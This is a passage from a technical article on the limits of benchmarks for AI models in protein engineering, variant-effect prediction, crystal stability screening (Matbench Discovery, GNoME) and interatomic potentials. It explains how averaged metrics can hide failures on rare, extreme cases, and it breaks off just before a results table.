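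Much of drug discovery consists of trying new ligands on a well-studied protein, and there the models do better. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested them on part of a coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å of the experimental pose. A revised version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reports that the three models put the ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of its true position in 90% to 92% of cases. The docking program DOCK3.7 did so in 80%, even though it had an experimental structure of the protein. The revised study also found accurate poses for ligands unlike those in the training data, which suggests that a familiar protein can partly make up for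 an unfamiliar ligand.

The models missed rare changes in the protein's shape, and the reviewers of the revised study call this a major limitation. They also note that docking was better for choosing which untested molecules to try in the laboratory.

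## Protein mutations and the few variants that matter

The other kind of protein model takes a protein's sequence and a mutation and returns a score. Protein engineers use the scores to choose which variants to make, hoping a few will work better than the natural protein. Geneticists use them to judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease.

Protein engineers are looking for the rare extremes, so when a model fails on them, the engineers miss a discovery. Such failures are hard to notice. People still experience a heatwave that nobody forecast, but if a model ranks a good variant too low, the laboratory never makes it and nobody learns that it would have worked.

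Many of these models learn only from natural sequences. A protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in millions of proteins, and it gives a mutation a low score if the new amino acid is improbable at that position. An alignment-based model learns from the sequences of one protein's relatives, lined up position by position. Neither needs laboratory measurements of the protein it scores, so researchers call these predictions zero-shot.

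### An average over 217 experiments

In a deep mutational scan, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. *ProteinGym* (Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, 2023) collected 217 scans of substitutions, which replace one or more amino acids with others. The scans cover about 2.4 million variants.

For each scan, they compare the model's ranking of the variants with the measured one, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

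ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of variants and dᵢ is the difference between variant i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

The leaderboard figure is an average of averages, according to the *ProteinGym* documentation on PyPI, a software index. The benchmark first averages all the scans of the same protein, so that much-studied proteins do not dominate. It then averages the proteins within each of five groups, according to whether the scan measured activity, binding, expression, stability or the fitness of the whole organism. The final figure is the mean of the five group averages.

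In the 2023 paper, TranceptEVE, a hybrid of a language model and an alignment-based model, ranked first with a score of 0.456. GEMME, an alignment-based model, scored 0.455. ESM-IF1, which works from the protein's three-dimensional structure, came eleventh with 0.422. But its overall score combines 0.624 on stability, far above TranceptEVE's 0.500, with only 0.324 on organismal fitness. An engineer who wanted a more stable protein would therefore have done better with ESM-IF1 than with TranceptEVE.

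### A good ranking that misses the ten best

Rank correlation gives every variant equal weight, but a laboratory may be able to make only the first few on a model's list. Notin and colleagues therefore also report two measures that focus on the top-ranked variants. One of them, top-k recall, is the share of the k best variants that the model places in its own top k. They set k at 10% of the variants, so random guessing would score about 10%.

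The other measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It starts from the sum

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the measured value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, of the variant that the model ranks in place i. The sum covers the top 10% of the model's list. First place counts in full, third place half and hundredth place about 15%. Dividing by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives the NDCG, which is at most 1.

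Suppose two models rank 1,000 variants. Model A puts 990 of them in perfect order but places the ten best at the bottom. Model B places the ten best first, in the right order, and shuffles the rest at random.

| Measure (higher is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Top-10% recall | 90% | 18% |
| NDCG, if measured values fall evenly from best to worst | 0.99 | 0.63 |
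| NDCG, if the ten best are ten times as good as the next | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Number of the ten best among the model's first ten | 0 | 10 |

Model A's correlation is about twice the highest on the 2023 leaderboard, yet a laboratory that worked down its ranking would have to make 990 variants before reaching any of the ten best. If the model had ranked those ten 101st to 110th, its correlation would be 0.999, and a laboratory that made the first hundred variants would still find none of them.

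Top-10% recall does not reveal the problem either, because the ten best variants are only a tenth of the top hundred. NDCG reveals it only if the best variants have measured values well above the rest. An engineer who can test only ten variants needs to know the model's recall for the top ten.

The real results are less extreme, but the measures still rank the models differently. TranceptEVE had the highest top-10% recall in the main comparison, at 23.0%, so it missed more than three quarters of the best tenth of variants. GEMME, almost level with it on rank correlation, had 21.1%. EVmutation, an older alignment-based model in 21st place on rank correlation, had 22.2%. These differences are small and could be partly luck, but they give designers a reason to check recall before choosing a model by its leaderboard position. Developers still tend to give most weight to the overall ranking. *Evolutionary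 profiles for protein fitness prediction*, which introduces a newer model, includes recall and NDCG but relies mainly on Spearman's correlation.

### Few relatives, many mutations and viruses

Notin and colleagues also broke down the correlations by the amount of related sequence data, the type of organism and the number of mutations. ESM-1v in the table is a protein language model.

| Scans | ESM-1v | ESM-IF1 | GEMME | TranceptEVE |
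|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| Proteins with many known relatives | 0.502 | 0.544 | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| Proteins with few known relatives | 0.326 | 0.300 | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| Human proteins | 0.458 | 0.415 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
| Viral proteins | 0.289 | 0.374 | 0.469 | 0.453 |
| Variants with one mutation | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| Variants with five or more mutations | 0.203 | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.382 |

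ESM-1v and ESM-IF1 beat the two top-ranked models on proteins with many relatives but do much worse on proteins with few. The leaderboard average shows only that ESM-1v and ESM-IF1 are somewhat worse overall.

Comparisons between the rows for different numbers of mutations call for more caution, because the rows cover different proteins. Only some of the scans include variants with several mutations. On the 32 human proteins in ProteinGym, *PRESCOTT* reports the opposite pattern, with all four models it compares doing better on multiple mutations than on single ones. ESCOTT's correlation, for example, was 0.524 on multiple mutations and 0.451 on single ones. Variants with many mutations are therefore not always harder to rank. It is safer to compare models within a row, and that comparison shows ESM-1v is clearly the weakest on heavily mutated variants.

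Larger language models have not solved these problems. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 scored 0.414 on the leaderboard, while the 15-billion-parameter version scored 0.401. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirm that performance on this task declines beyond a certain model size. They found that size, training data and chance can all make a model's probabilities diverge from real fitness.

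Newer tests on viruses also show weak results for language models. *ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 79 scans of viral proteins. The ESM family had average correlations of 0.17 to 0.20 and found about 14% to 15% of the top tenth of variants. BLOSUM62, a table from 1992 that scores how readily evolution swaps one amino acid for another, had 0.21 and 16%. The ProGen2 family did best, with 0.29 and 20%. These averages use absolute correlations, so a ranking in reverse order counts as much as a correct one, but the signed values put the models in nearly the same order.

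They left out alignment-based models, which *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* includes. On 45 viral proteins, these models did much better than general language models, even with few related sequences available, as happens early in an outbreak. But for more than half of the viruses that the World Health Organization considers priority pandemic threats, none of the current models gave reliable predictions.

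One possible explanation is that language models see too few viral proteins in training. Vieira, Lin and Wilke (2026) tested this on 41 viral and 33 cellular scans in *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models*. They used a supervised method, which learns from some of a scan's measurements and predicts the rest. Extra training on up to 2.7 million viral sequences narrowed the gap but did not close it.

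Vieira and colleagues then tried a baseline with no language model, which predicts that a new mutation will have the average effect of the known mutations at the same position. This baseline beat the language model on most of the viral scans. At many positions in the viral proteins, different mutations had nearly the same effect, so there was little to predict beyond the average. When they kept only the positions where the effects differed widely, the language model beat the baseline and the gap between viral and cellular proteins almost disappeared.

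Part of the apparent weakness on viruses may therefore come from the experiments. The experiments probably do not explain all of the zero-shot results, since GEMME does as well on ProteinGym's viral proteins as on its human ones.

### Training on some variants and testing on others

The success of the position averages also points to a form of leakage. If a test splits mutations at random, a model can learn from some mutations at a position and be tested on others at the same position. In ProteinGym's supervised tests, a simple model that received only the list of mutations had a correlation of 0.579 on a random split, but 0.064 when the test held out whole stretches of the protein. The best model, ProteinNPT, fell from 0.730 to 0.547.

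FLIP, a benchmark that Dallago and colleagues published in 2021, uses training and test splits that imitate an engineer's problem more directly. *Exploring Large Protein Language Models in Constrained Evaluation Scenarios* (2025) describes its three sources of data, which cover the binding protein GB1, the shell of a virus (AAV) that carries genes into cells, and the melting temperatures of many proteins. In some of the GB1 splits, models train on variants with few mutations and have to rank those with more. In the "low-vs-high" split, they train only on variants that work no better than the natural protein and have to rank those that work better. This resembles Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment, except that the extremes missing from the training data are the successful variants.

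### Designs measured in the laboratory

A benchmark of existing data can include only variants that somebody has already made. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024) trained models on one- and two-mutation variants of GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They then had the models design new variants and measured them.

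Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in the preprint of the same study. A search program repeatedly altered the sequence to find variants that had high predicted scores and were 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations away from the natural protein. Eight models each supplied 41 designs at each distance, or 1,968 in all. Yeast cells produced the designs and carried them to the cell surface. Reaching the surface is a sign that a protein has folded. The researchers then measured which designs bound to the antibody.

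All the models produced working designs at 5 and 10 mutations, but success fell sharply beyond that. The two simplest models, one that adds up the separate effects of mutations and a basic neural network, did best. Nearly all of their designs at 5 and 10 mutations bound more strongly than natural GB1. In a closer test of 20 selected designs, all five binders with 5 or 10 mutations beat the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations did worse.

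The more complex networks, which detect patterns that recur along the sequence or across the structure, failed differently. Some of their designs still reached the cell surface with 50 mutations, which left only about a tenth of the original sequence unchanged. A test of folding alone would have counted these designs as successes, but they no longer bound the antibody.

A different model had done best on the benchmark. Before the laboratory work, Fahlberg and colleagues tested how well each model could find the 100 best of 121,174 known variants with four mutations. The graph network, which uses the protein's structure, had the highest recall however many variants the models could pick, but few of its ten-mutation designs bound strongly. Recall of the best variants is closer to what a designer needs than a rank correlation is, but here it did not identify the best model for designs further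 from the data.

Disagreement between copies of a network was a warning sign that users could check without a laboratory. The researchers trained 100 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies agreed on variants with up to two mutations and disagreed increasingly on variants with more. Using the median of the 100 predictions, or one chosen from the low end, gave designs about as good as those of the simplest models.

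How far a model can extrapolate probably depends on the protein and the data. *Lighting up protein design* discusses a more encouraging case, in which Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues used a neural network to design fluorescent proteins. Some of the designs did not glow, but the results suggest that data on single mutations and on interactions within small groups of them can be enough for this kind of design.

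*Benchmarking and Experimental Validation of Machine Learning Strategies for Enzyme Engineering* reports that models trained to predict enzymes' reaction rates did well on data from the usual databases but lost their advantage on independent data. In a laboratory test of 150 mutants, the selections from one of these models, UniKP, were worse than random ones, while those from the zero-shot model ESM-1v were the most useful.

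### Harmful variants called harmless

In diagnosis, the worse error may be to score a disease-causing variant as harmless. ProteinGym tests models on about 63,000 variants in 2,525 human genes, with labels from ClinVar, a public archive of expert judgements. It scores each model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over genes. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful variant as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. TranceptEVE scored 0.920, and the top model, ClinPred, scored 0.981.

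The number of harmful variants a model misses depends on where a laboratory sets the threshold, so AUC alone doesn't determine it. As a rough guide, if the scores of harmful and harmless variants follow bell curves of equal width and the laboratory accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless variants, a model with an AUC of 0.920 would miss about 37% of the harmful ones, and a model with an AUC of 0.981 would miss about 10%.

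ClinPred's figure is probably too high for new variants. It was trained on clinical labels, and Notin and colleagues tested it on all available labels, including any it was trained on. Leakage can also come from data on how common each variant is, since experts often label a variant harmless because many healthy people carry it. BayesDel, another predictor, had an AUC of 0.972 with this information and 0.925 without it. The information helps least with variants that nobody has recorded before, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

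Laboratory scans offer a partial check because their measurements do not come from clinical labels. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) compared 97 predictors on 36 human proteins. Those that agreed better with the scans were generally also better at classifying disease variants, especially among predictors with no clinical training data. A predictor that ranks variants well within each gene can still miss harmful ones if a laboratory uses the same threshold for every gene, because nobody has yet found a principled way to make scores comparable between genes.

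## Screening for stable materials

Materials chemists, like protein engineers, look for a few good candidates among many poor ones. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) estimates that researchers have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements in the laboratory and simulated about ten million. Basic chemical rules allow some ten billion four-element combinations alone. Most of these would not form stable crystals, so the first step is to find the ones that would.

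The standard check for stability is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy. DFT has used as much as 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. AI models are far faster, and researchers use them to choose which candidates to check with DFT.

### Energy above the convex hull

A compound's formation energy is its energy per atom minus the energy of the pure elements it contains. If this is negative, the compound will not break down into those elements, but it may still break down into other compounds.

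Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB with a formation energy of −0.30 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and the candidate is A₃B. Half of the candidate's atoms could form AB and the other half could remain as pure A, giving a mixture with an energy of −0.15 eV per atom. If the candidate's formation energy is −0.12 eV per atom, it lies 0.03 eV above the mixture and would tend to break down. If it is −0.17, the candidate lies 0.02 eV below the mixture and counts as a new stable compound.

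In general, the energy above the hull is

E_hull = E_f(candidate) − min Σ wᵢ E_f(i),

where E_f is the formation energy, wᵢ is the share of the atoms that goes into known material i, and the minimum covers every mixture with the candidate's overall composition. On a graph of energy against composition, the best mixtures form the lower edge of a convex shape, the convex hull. Researchers predict that a candidate is stable if its energy above the hull is zero or less.

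The hull is only a guide to what a laboratory can make. Some real materials lie above it and persist because they break down very slowly or because heat stabilises them. Each new stable compound also lowers the hull, which can leave earlier discoveries above it, so that they no longer count as stable.

### Small errors near the boundary

Formation energies vary by several eV per atom, but whether a material is stable often depends on a few hundredths. The best model in Riebesell and colleagues' table has an average error of 0.033 eV per atom. If its errors followed a bell curve, a candidate 0.10 eV per atom above the hull would have less than a 1% chance of being misclassified as stable, while one 0.02 above it would have a 31% chance.

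The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on how many candidates lie close to the stability boundary at zero. Riebesell and colleagues used a test set in which candidates are most concentrated near that boundary. They use the name "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds a candidate's distance from the boundary.

### What Matbench Discovery measures

Riebesell and colleagues built a benchmark, Matbench Discovery, around this decision. Under the published rules, models can train on about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. Another group generated the test crystals by replacing elements in Materials Project crystals with chemically similar ones over five rounds, then ran DFT calculations on the resulting crystals. Riebesell and colleagues removed crystals that matched a training crystal or another test crystal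 in both structure and arrangement of elements. Of the 215,488 that remained, 32,942 (15.3%) were on or below the hull of the training data.

A model receives each crystal before DFT has moved the atoms to their resting positions, as it would in a real search. The main measures are precision (the share of the model's finds that are really stable) and recall (the share of stable crystals it finds). The F1 score combines them:

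F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The discovery acceleration factor is precision divided by the share of stable crystals in the test set. It compares the model with picking candidates at random, and its maximum here is about 6.5.

| Model | Average error (eV per atom) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 80% | 86% | 0.831 |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 51% | 76% | 0.613 |
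| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39% | 69% | 0.500 |
| Dummy (the average energy, or a random guess at stability) | 0.124 | 15% | 23% | 0.185 |
| MEGNet | 0.130 | 45% | 59% | 0.510 |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 44% | 61% | 0.507 |

MEGNet and CGCNN have larger average errors than a dummy model that predicts the same energy for every crystal, but their precision is almost three times as high. CGCNN+P, a version of CGCNN also trained on distorted crystals, has an 18% smaller average error than CGCNN but is slightly worse at picking stable crystals. More of its predictions lie right at the boundary between stable and unstable, where a small error can change the classification. Among the best models, the ranking by average error mostly agrees with the ranking by success at picking stable crystals.

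The models differed more in their false positives than in the stable materials they missed. Among the interatomic potentials, which also learn the forces on atoms, recall ranged from about 75% to 86% and precision from 44% to 77%. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that the models overpredict stability because the Materials Project contains an unusually high share of stable crystals.

The best model also depends on how many candidates a laboratory can check. CHGNet has low overall precision, but among the crystals it ranks as most stable, it is more precise than several models with much higher F1 scores.

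### One stable candidate in a hundred

Stable candidates can be much rarer in real searches than in this test set. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are stable, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly passes 5% of the rest. It passes 900 stable candidates and 4,950 unstable ones, so only about 15% of the candidates it passes are stable. The model still classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly, but rejecting every candidate would be 99% correct.

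The same calculation works for a real model. According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, eSEN-30M-OAM, a leading model of 2025, finds 92.3% of the stable crystals and wrongly labels 1.3% of the unstable ones as stable. The table shows the precision of both models for different shares of stable candidates.

| Share of candidates that are stable | Example model | eSEN-30M-OAM |
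|---|---|---|
| 15.3%, as in Matbench Discovery | 76% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% |

This assumes the false alarm rate stays the same. The rate would be lower if the extra unstable candidates were far above the hull, and higher if they were clustered just above it.

Even 15% precision can be very useful when the next step is a DFT calculation. Researchers would need 5,850 calculations instead of 100,000 and would still find nine tenths of the stable crystals. That is an acceleration factor of 15, more than twice the maximum possible on Matbench Discovery, so factors from different test sets are not comparable. But if a laboratory went straight from the model's list to synthesis, more than four in five attempts would be on unstable crystals. Riebesell and colleagues expect the share of undiscovered stable crystals to fall as researchers fill in the hull, which will make false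 positives a bigger problem.

### The leaders in late 2026

In late November 2026, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT led the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, with an F1 of 0.935, a precision of 93.1% and an average error of 0.017 eV per atom. The third-place model had a higher precision, at 94.2%. Most of the leading models trained on millions of crystals from outside the Materials Project. F1 makes up half of the overall score, and the rest covers the vibrations and positions of atoms, which is why eqV2 M could rank 42nd with an F1 of 0.917.

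The top eight models have F1 scores between 0.924 and 0.935. eSEN-30M-OAM, from March 2025, scores 0.925, so the best F1 has risen by only about 0.01 since then. The rankings change quickly. In February, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that its PET-OAM-XL had reached first place, but by late November the model was eighth.

The average errors of the top eight models on Matbench Discovery span only 0.002 eV per atom. We may learn little about real crystals from a difference this small, because DFT databases disagree with one another by more. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) compared the AFLOW database with two others, Alexandria and OQMD, which use the same basic approximation with different settings. For a typical alloy, two databases differed by 0.006 to 0.008 eV per atom. The average difference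 was 0.016 to 0.030 eV per atom, even without the few most extreme cases.

Hart and Pursley then scored Alexandria as if it were a model, with AFLOW as the ground truth. On the alloys that both databases contain, Alexandria had an F1 of 0.913, while the AI models eqV2 and eSEN had 0.936 and 0.923. They point out that the higher scores mean the models match AFLOW's particular settings more closely than Alexandria does, not that the models are more accurate than DFT.

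The comparison does not apply exactly to Matbench Discovery, because its test crystals were calculated with the same DFT settings as the Materials Project. Disagreement between databases therefore does not directly limit scores there, but a model can gain the last few thousandths by reproducing one database's conventions more faithfully.

Larger differences between models still matter, although they can depend on the type of material. MatterSim-5M has a slightly higher F1 than MACE-MPA on Matbench Discovery (0.862 and 0.852), but on the AFLOW alloys MACE-MPA scores 0.839 and MatterSim-5M scores 0.736. For the alloy test, Hart and Pursley used a looser definition of stability and first removed faulty reference energies, including MACE-MPA's for iron, so the scores are not comparable between the two tests. But a user who chose between these models by their F1 on Matbench Discovery would have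 picked the worse one for alloys.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) wrote in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that the stable crystals "could power future technologies". GNoME's models proposed candidates, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next round.

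The two totals are measured against different hulls. The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with previously known materials, but many competed with one another, and only about 380,000 remained on the hull once it included the new crystals. Matbench Discovery has the same problem to a lesser degree: only about 20,000 of its roughly 33,000 "stable" test crystals would remain on a hull that included all of them.

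In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list of stable crystals and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure type. About 11% of the listed compounds contained one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium and plutonium, so most of those are unlikely to have a practical use.

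Their most far-reaching criticism concerns the arrangement of similar atoms. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and almost the same size. In a real sample they would almost certainly mix at random, giving the known structure of La₂SeO₂. The DFT calculations describe small repeating units at absolute zero and leave out the entropy that favours mixing. GNoME's list can therefore include an ordered version of a disordered material as a new crystal.

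Later calculations support this criticism. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested what happens when similar atoms in a crystal swap places. The arrangements were interchangeable below 300 kelvin, about room temperature, in 18 of 23 GNoME crystals and in none of the ten experimental crystals. The 23 GNoME crystals had already failed a plausibility test, so the result does not show how common the problem is across the whole list.

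The problem has also appeared in the laboratory. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes a crystal proposed by another AI system, MatterGen. When researchers tried to make it, they got a disordered version that turned out to be a known material.

How novel GNoME's crystals are depends on the measure. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of them with experimental records since 1980. The records contained the same combination of elements for 3.6% of the crystals, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to one. The 5,000 were a curated selection, so the full list may be less novel.

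According to Silicon Republic, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stands by "all claims" in the GNoME paper. 404 Media quotes the critics as saying that the overall compositions are credible, which gives them "confidence that the underlying approach is sound". *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that experimenters had recently made seventeen of the predicted structures. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this count does not give a success rate.

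The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. The energies had been checked with DFT, so the 380,000 figure is reasonable as a count of crystals with low calculated energy, but it is not a count of useful materials. Cheetham told Nature in 2025 that discovering a compound is "a totally different thing" from discovering a functional material.

A better score on Matbench Discovery would not settle the dispute, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same kind of DFT calculation. Riebesell and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can include artificial arrangements of atoms. A model with a perfect score would classify as stable every artificial arrangement that DFT does.

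### Leaving out elements and structure types

Materials researchers often check how a model handles unfamiliar cases by leaving a whole group of materials out of its training data and then testing it on that group. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Each test left out all materials that shared a feature, such as a certain element or crystal symmetry.

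Most of the tests were easy. Li and colleagues scored predictions of formation energy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. ALIGNN, a neural network, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 for every symmetry group left out. A slightly stretched cubic crystal no longer counts as cubic, so training data without cubic crystals can still contain near copies of them, much as in the protein benchmarks.

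Crystals with five or more elements were another supposedly hard case. Li and colleagues found that 92% of them lay in regions that simpler crystals in the training data already covered well, and ALIGNN's error on crystals with five or more elements was lower than on an ordinary random test. GNoME's developers had presented success on these crystals as an ability that emerges in large models.

Compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were hard to predict. When Li and colleagues left oxygen out of the training data, 87% of the oxygen compounds in one database fell outside the region the training data covered, and ALIGNN's R² on those compounds was close to zero. The random forest, a simple method, had the largest average error of the five models on an ordinary test with Materials Project data, but it ranked first or second on these three elements.

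More data could also make the predictions worse. As the training set without hydrogen grew from about 10,000 to a million crystals, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. But much of the error was systematic (the predicted energies were too high), so the models could still help rank candidates.

Developers would not normally leave out oxygen, and Riebesell and colleagues warn that tests that do so can be unrepresentative of real searches. Results on the easy tests also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues treat an R² of 0.95 as roughly equivalent to an average error of 0.15 eV per atom, which is good for formation energies but several times too large to tell whether a crystal near the hull is stable.

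### Property values beyond the training range

For many uses, the best material would be harder, or more extreme in some other property, than any known material. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict such extremes by keeping the highest 5% of values out of the training data. In its plots for two properties, three established methods never predicted a value above the training range, so a search using them would have found no materials that beat the existing record.

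The paper's own method starts from a known material and predicts how the property changes with composition. To predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, it started from BiHoPd. It had already learned from a similar pair in the training data, B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, which have the nearby elements thorium and dysprosium in place of uranium and holmium.

Segal and colleagues also measured how many of a model's top picks were among the best materials. They multiplied the weight of ordinary materials in the test by 19, because ordinary materials outnumber extreme ones by 95 to 5 in the data. The table compares their method with two established methods. Bulk modulus measures a material's resistance to compression, and shear modulus measures its resistance to changes of shape.

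| Property | Average error on extremes: ridge regression | CrabNet | New method | Correct top picks: ridge regression | CrabNet | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap, AFLOW (eV) | 2.59 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 16% | 14% | 22% |
| Bulk modulus, Materials Project (GPa) | 151 | 57.8 | 45.8 | 22% | 14% | 60% |
| Shear modulus, Materials Project (GPa) | 134.5 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 28% | 20% | 53% |

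Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, has much larger errors than the neural network CrabNet on all three properties, but more of its top picks are correct. The new method has the highest share of correct top picks in these cases. For shear modulus in AFLOW, however, only 7% of its top picks are correct, no better than ridge regression.

A model can also predict values beyond its training range and still be too imprecise for screening. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a model with an R² of 0.975 for formation energies outside the training range, where CGCNN's predictions stayed close to the range. But the model's root mean square error was 0.205 eV per atom, again far too large for deciding which materials near the hull are stable.

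Screening may not require predicting exact values. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) reviews an earlier study that held out the top 1% of materials for each of six properties. Models that classified materials as extraordinary or not did better than models that predicted a number. According to that study, either approach would probably fail on a material whose extreme value came from a physical mechanism missing from the training data.

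## Simulating atoms in rare configurations

Whether a crystal is stable depends on its energy when the atoms are at rest. How fast a battery charges or when a metal cracks depends on how the atoms move. Researchers simulate this movement with interatomic potentials, using a method called molecular dynamics. For each atom i, the potential supplies the force

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ,

where E is the predicted energy of all the atoms and xᵢ is the atom's position. Dividing the force by the atom's mass gives its acceleration. The program moves every atom a tiny distance, works out the forces in the new positions and repeats. One step usually covers 0.25 to 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so five nanoseconds take at least 2.5 million steps. DFT can also supply the forces, and researchers check AI potentials against such simulations, but it is practical only for a few hundred atoms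 and short times.

Developers usually report a potential's average force error over a set of snapshots. In most snapshots, nearly all the atoms are close to their resting positions. Diffusion, fracture and chemical reactions depend on atoms briefly passing through rare arrangements, and errors there hardly affect the average.

### How an error in a barrier changes a rate

An atom in a crystal vibrates around its site and occasionally jumps to a neighbouring one. On the way, it has to squeeze past other atoms, and the energy rises to a peak. The height of that peak is the barrier, E_b. The Arrhenius formula gives the rate of jumps:

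rate = A exp(−E_b / k_BT),

where A is roughly the number of attempts per second (often around ten trillion), T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, k_BT is about 0.026 eV. If a model puts the barrier 0.1 eV too low, its predicted rate is about 50 times too high. At 1,000 kelvin, the same error changes the rate only about threefold.

The reference values are uncertain too. In *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions*, Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam (2025) put the typical error of DFT barriers at about 0.06 eV. An error of that size is enough to change a rate tenfold at room temperature.

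In aluminium, an atom has to cross an energy barrier of 0.59 eV, according to DFT, to move into a neighbouring empty site, or vacancy. At room temperature, only about one attempt in ten billion succeeds. *Discrepancies and error evaluation metrics for machine learning interatomic potentials* (Liu, He and Mo, 2023) cites an earlier AI potential for aluminium with an average force error of only 0.03 eV per ångström. The barrier it predicted was still wrong by 0.1 eV, although its training data included vacancies and their movement.

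### Force errors on migrating atoms

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in six potentials for silicon. They took 200 snapshots from DFT simulations at 1,230 kelvin, 100 with a migrating vacancy and 100 with a migrating interstitial (an extra atom between the regular sites). Most of the potentials had a force RMSE below 0.3 eV per ångström over all the atoms in these snapshots, compared with a typical force of 1.7 eV per ångström.

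The errors were much larger on the atoms in the middle of a jump. For most potentials, 8% to 25% of the forces on these atoms were wrong by more than 0.5 eV per ångström in strength, and 40% to 70% were off by more than 15 degrees in direction. A DFT calculation at a coarser setting made strength errors this large on less than 0.5% of the atoms and direction errors this large on about 1%.

Migrating atoms make up less than 1% of typical test sets, so their errors have little effect on the overall RMSE, just as heat records have little effect on a global average.

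The errors affected the simulations. For interstitials, DFT simulations gave an effective barrier of 0.30 eV, while the potentials gave 0.12 to 0.74 eV. With one potential, the silicon melted when it should have stayed solid. Only the potential that gave 0.12 eV had interstitials in its training data, so including a rare case in training did not guarantee a good result.

Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a score that covers only migrating atoms:

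P = C_F × C_θ.

C_F summarises the errors in the strength of the force, and C_θ summarises those in its direction. Each is the area under a curve that shows the share of atoms with an error below a given size, scaled so that a perfect potential gets 1. Developers can compute the score from a set of snapshots alone, without running a long simulation for every candidate potential.

Of 81 potentials, those that scored higher than a coarse DFT calculation also predicted the interstitial barrier well in simulations. The predictions of lower-scoring potentials varied much more, although a few were still right.

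The researchers also replaced 54% of the training structures with ones containing migrating interstitials. After retraining, the potential that had given 0.74 eV gave 0.33 eV. But potentials that scored better on interstitials tended to score worse on vacancies, so developers may have to choose which rare event matters more.

Other materials can have the same problem without any sign of it in the usual test. *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2024) describes potentials for 112 materials. All had very small average errors, but the potentials for ten of the materials needed several rounds of retraining on newly found configurations before their predictions became reliable.

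### Accurate forces and collapsing simulations

A simulation can also break down entirely. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested nine kinds of AI potential on water, small organic molecules, a short peptide and a solid that conducts lithium. They trained each potential separately for each substance. The table shows results for simulations of 64 water molecules meant to run for 500 picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds). The diffusion coefficient measures how quickly the molecules spread out, and its true value is 2.3 in the table's units.

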